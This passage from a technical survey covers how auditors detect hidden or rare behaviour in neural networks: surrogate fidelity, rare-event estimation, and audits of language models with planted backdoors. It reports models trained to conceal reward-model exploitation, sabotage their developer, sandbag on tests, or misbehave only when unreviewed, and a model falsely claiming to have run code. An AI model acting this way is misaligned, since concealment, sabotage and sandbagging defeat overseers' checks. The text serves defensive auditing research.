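Path length accounts for most of the difference in the last row. If each step avoided error nodes independently, with probability equal to the completeness score, the shares would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. The cross-layer transcoder has nearly as much error at each step but fewer steps. Even so, 39 per cent of the influence runs through error nodes.

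Error nodes dominate the diagrams for some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the diagram could not show what had led to the refusal. They find this unsurprising, since the transcoder was trained on little text of that kind. This seriously limits auditors, because triggers and attempts to evade safeguards are often unusual text too.

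An AI Safety Camp project, described in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked for the rule inside one set of error nodes. Gemma 2 2B had to choose a verb that agreed with "girls" after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The team replaced the autoencoder errors at the last word, in all but the last two layers, with their averages over the dataset, which is sensible if their variation is noise. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for the right verb and 0 is its preference when everything is replaced by averages, the score fell to 0.13. The team then restored about 25 readable features at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

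The natural reading is that those later features depend on information in the errors. Alternatively, the averages may have produced activations unlike any the network normally has, causing later layers to malfunction. However, errors copied from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb, so they must contain information about the sentence. This counts against the second explanation. The team calls its results preliminary, and they cover one task in one model. They resemble Jacobsson's grammar example, where the number of the noun looked random until another round of splitting separated singular from plural, but nobody has yet turned the error here into a readable rule.

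Error terms are now used with other kinds of model too. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, keeps them separate from constant terms so that their size can indicate the transcoder's quality, but size alone would not have revealed the problem with the verb.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A small residual can also become important on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues investigated why their four-dimensional version of a bracket-matching model failed on new patterns. The language had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep in training. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last one still open, which it does by looking for a bracket at the same depth. The simplified versions preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. That was enough for familiar patterns, but on new ones they tended to pick a bracket an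 even number of levels away from the right one.

The original network was correct about 75 per cent of the time on brackets nested more than ten deep. An eight-dimensional simplified version failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded, so it made the original look less capable than it was.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. The model normally spreads its attention over several earlier positions, but Friedman and colleagues gave all of it to the highest-scoring one. The simplified model agreed closely with the original on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The small amounts of attention it discarded made no difference on shallow brackets but caused some of the original's mistakes on deep ones, so dismissing them as noise would lead to overestimating the original's accuracy there.

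The same problem appeared, less consistently, in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time, then measured how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model had got right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy names used earlier in the code. With it simplified, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement did not drop in this way on more deeply nested Java, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

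Part of the explanation is that the reduced versions were fitted to 1,000 training sequences and kept the directions in which those varied most. A direction that varies little across those sequences is dropped, even if the model relies on it for other inputs. Adding unfamiliar inputs to the sample might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that an important feature can have low variance even when the sample contains it.

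*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment showing that variance can be a poor guide to effect. Researchers split a model's internal vector for a concept into a component with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance and a remainder. When they replaced the small component with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder. The experiment didn't test whether autoencoders miss the small component, but losing it would barely change a score based on variance.

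### The proxy fidelity problem

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, argues that the absence of "deception circuits" in a proxy proves very little about the original network. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal steps, so a mechanism can be missing from the proxy and present in the original. Researchers may also end up studying a circuit that exists only in the proxy.

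Good reconstruction does not prevent either mistake. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of autoencoder, with the same number of features, explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in their dictionaries.

The survey's main suggestion is to compare interventions as well as outputs. In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and records the new output. If the same swaps keep producing the same results in the surrogate and the network, that is evidence that they compute their outputs in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues ran a related check on their corrected model, which matched every activation of the original exactly on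 the prompt they used. They then made the same small change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

The results of interventions still depend on which inputs and values a researcher chooses. Suppose the example network computes the XOR of its first two bits as one internal value, checks for the trigger as another, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The XOR surrogate has only the first value. If a researcher swaps that value between random inputs in both models, the outputs differ only when the receiving input contains the trigger and the copied XOR is 0. This happens in one swap in 131,072, the same rate at which the surrogate is wrong without any intervention. Swapping the trigger check between random inputs would expose the difference just as rarely. Copying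 the check from an input that contains the trigger would expose the difference in half of all swaps, but the researcher would have to know the trigger to choose such an input, and the surrogate contains no information about it.

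## Estimating the chance of a rare output

An auditor who doesn't know a network's trigger can still ask how often the network departs from its surrogate. The simplest way to find out is to run both on random inputs and count the disagreements. On the example network, the XOR surrogate is wrong on one input in 131,072, so the chance that 100,000 random queries show no disagreement is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{131{,}072}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.763}\approx 47\%.$$

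The auditor needs about 393,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one disagreement. That is more than the 262,144 inputs that exist, because random draws repeat some inputs and miss others. Trying every input once would be quicker here, but real networks have far too many inputs for that.

Even if $n$ random checks find no failures, they give an upper bound on the true failure rate $p$. The probability that all $n$ checks pass is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $np$ is 3. The rate is therefore below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For 100,000 checks, the bound is 3 in 100,000, about four times the true rate on the example network.

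The bound assumes nothing about the network, but it holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. It is also loose for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a billion tests without a failure would still be compatible with about seven failures a day.

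### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Wu and Hilton use the term *low probability estimation* for estimating rates too small to measure by random sampling. They asked how often a random input makes a deterministic language model output a particular target token. They studied three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters.

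The true rates came from running the models on $2^{32}$ inputs, or about 4.3 billion, and the target tokens were chosen to have rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only $2^{16}$ model calls, or 65,536. With that budget, simple counting has a 52 per cent chance of never seeing the target token at the highest of these rates, and almost always misses it at the lowest, which gives an estimate of zero.

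Two of their four methods use *importance sampling*. Instead of the original distribution $p$, they draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the target token, then correct for the favouritism with a weight:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the target token, and the last factor is 1 if $M(x) = t$ and 0 otherwise.

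On the example network, an auditor could draw each of bits 3 to 18 as a 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. About 9 per cent of the draws would then show a disagreement with the XOR surrogate. The auditor would weight each disagreement by $(0.5/0.9)^{16}$, or about 0.00008, so the estimate would on average equal the correct 7.6 in a million. A thousand draws would typically give an estimate within about 10 per cent of that figure, but the auditor would have to know to favour 1s.

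Wu and Hilton's methods look for a good $q$ automatically. They use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the target token's logit. The first method, ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling), treats each position in the input separately. It averages gradients over many inputs to get a score $s_i(v)$ for how much token $v$ at position $i$ would raise the target's logit. It then draws the token at that position with probability proportional to

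$$p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T},$$

where a lower temperature $T$ means stronger favouritism.

The second method, MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling), scores whole inputs, so it can find tokens that raise the target's logit only in combination. It aims to sample inputs from a distribution $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}$, where $z_t(x)$ is the target's logit. Sampling directly from this distribution isn't possible, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q(x)$.

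If neither search finds an input that produces the target, the estimate is exactly zero. This would probably happen with the example network, since changing one bit at a time gives a search almost no information about the trigger.

### Fitting a distribution and reading off its tail

Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call *activation extrapolation*, don't need to find such an input. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, so both are stochastic surrogates of a deterministic model.

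The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records a margin for each input, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit. The margin is zero when the target has the highest logit. GLD treats the margin as a draw from a bell curve with the observed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so its basic estimate is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $\mu/\sigma$. If the average margin is three standard deviations below zero, for example, the estimate is about 1 in 740.

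Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's final activation, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits. QLD first rescales the recorded activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the shortest vector that would make the model output the target, and splits each activation into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder. It combines every first part with every remainder and calculates what share of the combinations would produce the target. 65,536 activations give 4.3 billion combinations, which is also the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true rates.

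They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. On this loss, both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than always guessing the best constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where tokens interact more.

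Giving QLD more samples soon stopped helping. Its combinations are realistic only if the two parts of an activation are independent, and more samples don't make them independent. The remaining error therefore comes from the misfit between that assumption and the network's actual activations.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the reasoning behind such estimates. If one knows the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, the natural guess for the chance that both happen is the product of those probabilities. The paper calls this the *presumption of independence* and stresses that one should revise the guess after finding a connection.

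Their examples come from prime numbers. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the presumption suggests that there are about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by 2. The known corrections raise this by only about 30 per cent. For $N$ of a million, the same calculation predicts about 5,200 pairs that differ by 1, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. If this rule is overlooked, the calculation gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, so the probability doesn't include the chance of having overlooked a rule.

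Two features in a network might each be active on one input in 1,000. Assuming they are independent gives an estimate of one in a million for the chance that both are active. If the same inputs activate both, the true rate is one in 1,000, so the estimate is a thousand times too low. If the features are never active together, the true rate is zero and the estimate is too high.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of features. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 features at once, each active on 1 per cent of inputs. Treating the features as independent gives a chance of $10^{-40}$, but if one topic activated all 20, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

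A bell curve can underestimate the chance of a rare output even when it fits nearly all the data perfectly. Suppose a network's margin for some output follows a bell curve whose mean is five standard deviations below the threshold, except when a 16-bit trigger like the one in the example network pushes the margin above it. A curve fitted to data without the trigger gives the output a 3 in 10 million chance. The trigger's true rate is 15 in a million, about 50 times higher.

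Including the trigger in the data would hardly help, because the trigger is so rare that the fitted mean and standard deviation would barely change. Even if it moved the margin to five standard deviations above the threshold, the estimate would still be 3 in 10 million.

The same kind of curve gives a much better estimate when fitted to the right internal value. Suppose the example network detects its trigger with a unit that adds up bits 3 to 18 and switches on when the total is 16. On ordinary inputs, the total has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. A bell curve with those figures puts the chance of a total above 15.5 at 9 in 100,000, about six times the true rate, and the auditor can calculate this without ever having seen the trigger. Because the input bits are independent, multiplying the sixteen probabilities of one half gives the exact answer, $2^{-16}$. Both estimates require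 the auditor to identify the unit and its threshold from the weights, so neither is possible from the outputs alone.

### Multilevel splitting and the cost of guessing too low

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. On the example network, about 3.8 per cent of inputs have at least twelve 1s among bits 3 to 18. Of those, 5.4 per cent have at least fourteen, and of those, 0.7 per cent have all sixteen. Multiplying the three fractions gives the trigger's rate of 15 in a million, and a few thousand samples at each level are enough to estimate each fraction. The method needs a score that rises before the event happens, such as the number of 1s, but that number can't be read from the network's output.

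Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's final activations. Their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), has five steps:

1. Record activations on 65,536 random inputs, rescale them as QLD does, and model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more likely.
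2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the best of the others.
3. Keep roughly the top 40 per cent, and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current level.
5. Repeat until the target's logit is the highest, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

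At 40 per cent per round, reaching a rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds.

Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with ITGIS, MHIS and QLD, using Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and true rates. The search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did, but its estimates were generally too high, most of all for the rarest tokens. One possible reason is that inputs with a large component in the target's direction may also raise the logits of competing tokens, and QLD's recombination breaks that link. GA-AMLS was closer to the true rates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

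To compare methods that return zeros, they used the loss

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

weighted so that the same relative error counts about equally at every rate. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha=1.5$, guessing ten times too low costs about as much as guessing ten times too high. With $\alpha=2$ and no $\varepsilon$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions, and the figures are comparable only within a row:

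| Cost of guessing too low | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as too high ($\alpha=1.5$) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Greater than too high ($\alpha=2$) | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS performs best, or about as well as QLD, when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. QLD performs best when underestimates are penalized more, because its estimates tend to be too high.

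The search methods come last in every row, although Wu and Hilton had ranked them first. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study treated estimates of zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for such an estimate, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. This turned zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor wouldn't know those true rates. But the penalty for a zero in their own loss depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the size of the search methods' losses depends partly on the value they chose. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

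The true rates are also uncertain, because at a rate of $10^{-9}$ even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, for a typical error of 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha=1.5$, though it kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

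An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate, as Parulekar and Liu suggest for conservative audits. But this bias was found in three small models and isn't guaranteed, and the bell curve in the trigger example underestimated the chance. A cautious auditor could also multiply the more accurate estimate by ten.

The choice of distribution affects GA-AMLS even more. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There was one with their usual Student-t distribution and eleven with a normal distribution. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions, so an auditor who had checked the normal distribution only on those could easily have trusted it on hexadecimal strings.

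Rerunning the method would not have revealed the problem because, as with LIME, repeatable estimates can be wrong. In a separate test with five runs per token, the runs typically agreed closely, while the errors varied between tokens by factors of five to a thousand or more. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the variance in the errors.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

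In the studies so far, the model is deterministic and the inputs are random. Commercial chatbots usually sample their tokens at random too, so the same prompt can occasionally produce a harmful answer. The probability of that answer comes from token sampling, so reporting it does not disguise systematic behaviour as randomness.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always picked the top token, but 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers to each were sampled at random. Testing only the top-token answer therefore makes the opposite mistake to a stochastic surrogate, because it represents varied behaviour as a single fixed response.

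They estimate the chance using importance sampling with an altered model. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse, draw answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. It works only if the altered model can produce every answer the original can, which they ensure by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities or by letting the original finish each answer.

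Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting that samples only from the original model. The method generates many answers at once and stops at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies answers in groups with few and drops some from groups with many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimates are correct on average for any choice of groups, but the estimate from a single run may be wrong. For one story prompt with a true rate of 12 in a million, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91 per cent of runs. Grouping by the model's activations early in the story, and by a toxicity score later, reduced this to between 3 and 9 per cent.

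A search designed for one kind of failure can also miss others. Liu and colleagues took samples generated to estimate the rate of very toxic stories and reused them to estimate the rate under a broader definition of toxicity. The two methods that learn to favour the original target underestimated the new rate by about 60 per cent, while most versions of the splitting method were within about 2 per cent of it.

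### When nobody can find the input

The case for surrogates is strongest when no feasible search can find the failure, as with the model that computes SHA-256. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more practical example: a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who don't think of that date may never include it in their prompts, but the part of the network that checks for it may be visible in the weights.

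So far this is mostly a hope. When the Alignment Research Center set out the approach in 2024, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. It also warned that features fitted to ordinary data may not be the ones that matter in rare cases. For example, a feature for "lethality" could help predict a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical inputs, so fitting to ordinary data would be unlikely to produce it.

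Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have had a clear success on networks with random weights. (This Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they calculate the distribution of a network's internal values one layer at a time, without running any inputs. They describe each layer's distribution by its *cumulants*. The first two orders are the averages and covariances, which fully describe a multivariate bell curve, and higher orders measure departures from it. The method uses the weights to calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

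The cumulant method was tested on networks 256 units wide that output 1 when a final value exceeds 3. With $N$ random samples, the typical error for an event of probability $p$ is about $\sqrt{p/N}$. This is larger than $p$ when $p$ is below $1/N$, so guessing zero is then better than sampling. With about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ samples require, the cumulant method had a relative error of under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about 2 in a million.

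The method's guarantees apply only to random weights. It is reasonable to presume independence there because nobody chose the weights to work together. Training selects weights that do work together, and someone who plants a trigger chooses such weights deliberately. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. They think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training or, if an adversary built the network, of how the adversary chose the weights. An auditor examining another company's model would rarely have either record.

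## What a surrogate can show an auditor about targeted behaviour

The XOR surrogate of the example network is right on 99.9992 per cent of all inputs, but on only half of those that contain the trigger. Average fidelity hides this because so few inputs contain it. In general, if a surrogate has an overall fidelity of $F$, its fidelity within a group that makes up a share $s$ of the inputs can be as low as

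$$1-\frac{1-F}{s},$$

or zero if this is negative. A surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity could therefore be wrong about one in five members of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, and about every member of a group that makes up 1 per cent.

### Rare behaviour and targeted behaviour

*Targeted behaviour* occurs only in response to a particular trigger, topic or group of people. It may be rare overall but common, or even universal, among the cases it targets.

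Suppose a bank's network rejects everyone from one small town, which accounts for one applicant in 500. A surrogate that ignores where people live approves half of them, as it does everyone else, so it is wrong on one application in 1,000. Another bank's surrogate might be wrong equally often, but about applicants scattered across the country. Both have an average fidelity of 99.9 per cent, but among the town's applicants the first surrogate is wrong half the time and the second only one time in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 applications has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the first surrogate's errors, while ten applications from the town would almost certainly include at least one.

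Several studies have compared surrogates' fidelity, or how closely they match the original model, across groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) used four datasets to test methods that imitate a model around one input and methods that imitate it everywhere. Fidelity differed by up to 7 per cent between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 per cent below the average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes the two measures used in these comparisons. One is the largest gap between any group and the overall average, and the other is the average gap between groups, which is presumably why the 21 per cent figure is so much larger than the 7 per cent figure.

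*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found that these disparities are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear. One would expect this from misfit, because a simple formula can't be right about everyone, and fitting it to minimise average error favours the largest groups.

Equal fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate accurately represents how a network treats a group. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, surrogates that left out race and gender misled law students. Those surrogates matched the bail model on at least 97 per cent of cases, so they must have matched it on at least 94 per cent of cases in any group that made up half the defendants.

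### Testing for a missing feature

A surrogate may also be wrong because the network used information that the auditor doesn't have. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed a test for this in *Distill-and-Compare*, as part of a method for auditing risk scores. They assume that the auditor can't query the scoring system and has only a dataset of people's features, scores and later outcomes.

The method fits two models to the same features. The *mimic model* predicts the score, so it is a surrogate of the scoring system. The *outcome model* predicts what actually happened, such as whether a defendant reoffended. Each model adds up separate contributions from each feature and each pair of features. Because these are separate, an auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age, say, from the mimic model's and see at which ages the scores are higher than the outcomes justify. The pair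 terms also let the models express an XOR of two bits, which LIME's formula can't do.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose rules were at least partly known. One was a published formula that uses three features to estimate whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The mimic model recovered the formula's weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was the Chicago police's risk score. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

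The rules behind COMPAS, the proprietary risk score for defendants, were unknown. The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcome model did, and white defendants a lower one. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the outcome model rated their risk highest. But the mimic model copied the score poorly, with a typical error of two points on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither a simpler linear model nor a more flexible random forest did noticeably better. An auditor could easily have attributed that error to noise.

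The missing-feature test checks whether the mimic and outcome models make their large errors on the same people. Suppose a scoring system gives extra points to the one defendant in ten who has broken parole, these defendants do reoffend more often, and the auditor's data omit parole violations. Both models would then underestimate these defendants, so their errors would be correlated.

For COMPAS, the 95 per cent interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the New York and Chicago scores, and for one from the lender Lending Club, no interval exceeded 0.03. Tan and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county, probably lack features that the score uses. Training the mimic model on more people would not have made up for this. Adding 3,000 people to its training data reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting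 the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Most of the residual was therefore misfit rather than sampling error.

This is direct evidence that the residual of a surrogate for a widely used system contained a rule, though it doesn't identify the missing feature. The two models could also make errors on the same people with no feature missing, if both the score and reoffending depended on a combination of three recorded features. That explanation is less likely because the random forest, which can learn such combinations, copied COMPAS no better.

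A more serious limitation for anyone looking for a trigger is that the test detects only features that also help to predict the outcome. If a score depended on the defendant's initials, the mimic model would make errors that the outcome model didn't, and the two models' errors would not be correlated. The test can also miss a feature that matters for everyone, because it compares the sizes of errors. If bit 2 were missing from the data on the example network, and the outcome always equalled the network's output, both models would predict one half for every input. All their errors would then be the same size, leaving no variation to correlate.

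### Audits of language models with planted behaviour

Language models have no short list of features for an auditor to check. To test auditing methods on them, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The original model behaves like the altered one on most prompts, so it is in effect a surrogate with very high average fidelity.

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an *auditing game* of this kind with four human teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the design and repeat it on a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model's training included documents about 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example,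 it recommends films after explaining photosynthesis, and it writes that July has "31.0 days". Such behaviours look like random quirks, but they all follow from one objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in only 13 per cent of single runs and tended to get stuck on its first hypotheses. Pooling findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Internal features and a search of the training data were the key tools. Both depended on unusually good access, since the autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the planted documents. The developers had also used the game while building the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

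In the public replication, questioning the model almost never revealed its objective after it had learned to conceal it, even when the automated questioner already knew the objective. But one feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder was active when the model added mentions of films, needless decimals, population figures or advice to vote, which links behaviours that seem unrelated from its outputs. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and no human team has tried to find the objective with it.

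*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The success rates depended on which tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
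| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools ran the model on many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered internal values helped on some models, but did worse than ordinary chat on models given the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations before getting this stronger training. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a real hidden behaviour would resemble. The scoring is also generous, since the agent is told that there is something to find and loses no points for nine wrong guesses.

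In one of the 14 behaviours, the model targets a group of people, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a group to test. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training.

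Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes altered models describe what they have learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59 per cent of *AuditBench* runs. *Introspection Adapters* gives 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0 per cent for its best, so the advantage may be very small. On the replicated model from the auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them. For models that comply with harmful requests only when these are in code, the descriptions often included the compliance but never the code, so the add-on can reveal a targeted behaviour without revealing its trigger.

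### When averages hide what an audit has found

An audit can also find targeted behaviour and then obscure it in a summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

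The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, although it had flagged nearly all the individual transcripts that contained sabotage. Changing twenty transcripts in a set of 2,100 from the lowest possible score to the highest would raise the average by less than 1 per cent of the scale. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. However, the models did not try to hide, and some of the sabotage also affected coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find.

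Auditors did much worse against models that deliberately underperform on tests, known as *sandbagging*. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which they were. For a clear win, the second team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50 per cent confident that each harmless one was.

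Auditors face similar difficulties with real models. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Developers can also design a model to look benign to explainers that perturb its inputs.

### Detecting a behaviour without its trigger

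Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a way to look for a behaviour without knowing when it occurs. They trained five models to misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody reviews the replies. One of them stops warning users about obvious dangers. Each of the five had a control model that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten kinds of attack, collecting 100 answers per model for each, but could not tell the five models from their controls.

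Each model was then trained briefly on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, with only 5 per cent of its weights allowed to change. All five models with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than their controls. The share of weights must be chosen carefully, because the models learn nothing if it is too small, and the controls come to show the behaviour just as strongly if it is too large.

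The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to draw out more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in language models. Kane and colleagues report that, for Qwen3.6-35B, the search found prompts that make the model claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Qwen learned to make this false claim 64 per cent as fully with 5 per cent of the trainable weights as with all of them, compared with zero for the other two behaviours.

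An auditor using this method has to guess the behaviour and write examples of it, but doesn't have to guess the trigger. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Checks on a residual

Five checks follow from this evidence and from the earlier experiments. Each excludes only some explanations of a residual.

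1. Send the same input several times with the same settings. If the network's answer never changes and the surrogate still gets it wrong, the network isn't behaving randomly on that input. If the answer does change when token sampling is off, the cause may be an omitted variable such as batch size. Repetition says nothing about inputs that the auditor never sends.

2. Train a second model to predict the residual, and test it on new data. Its inputs should include features that the surrogate doesn't use, even race or sex if the network supposedly ignores them. They should also include the features that the surrogate does use. Bit 2 alone can't predict the errors of the bit-1 surrogate, for example, but bits 1 and 2 together predict them almost perfectly. Failure rules out only rules that the second model could have learned from the data it had.

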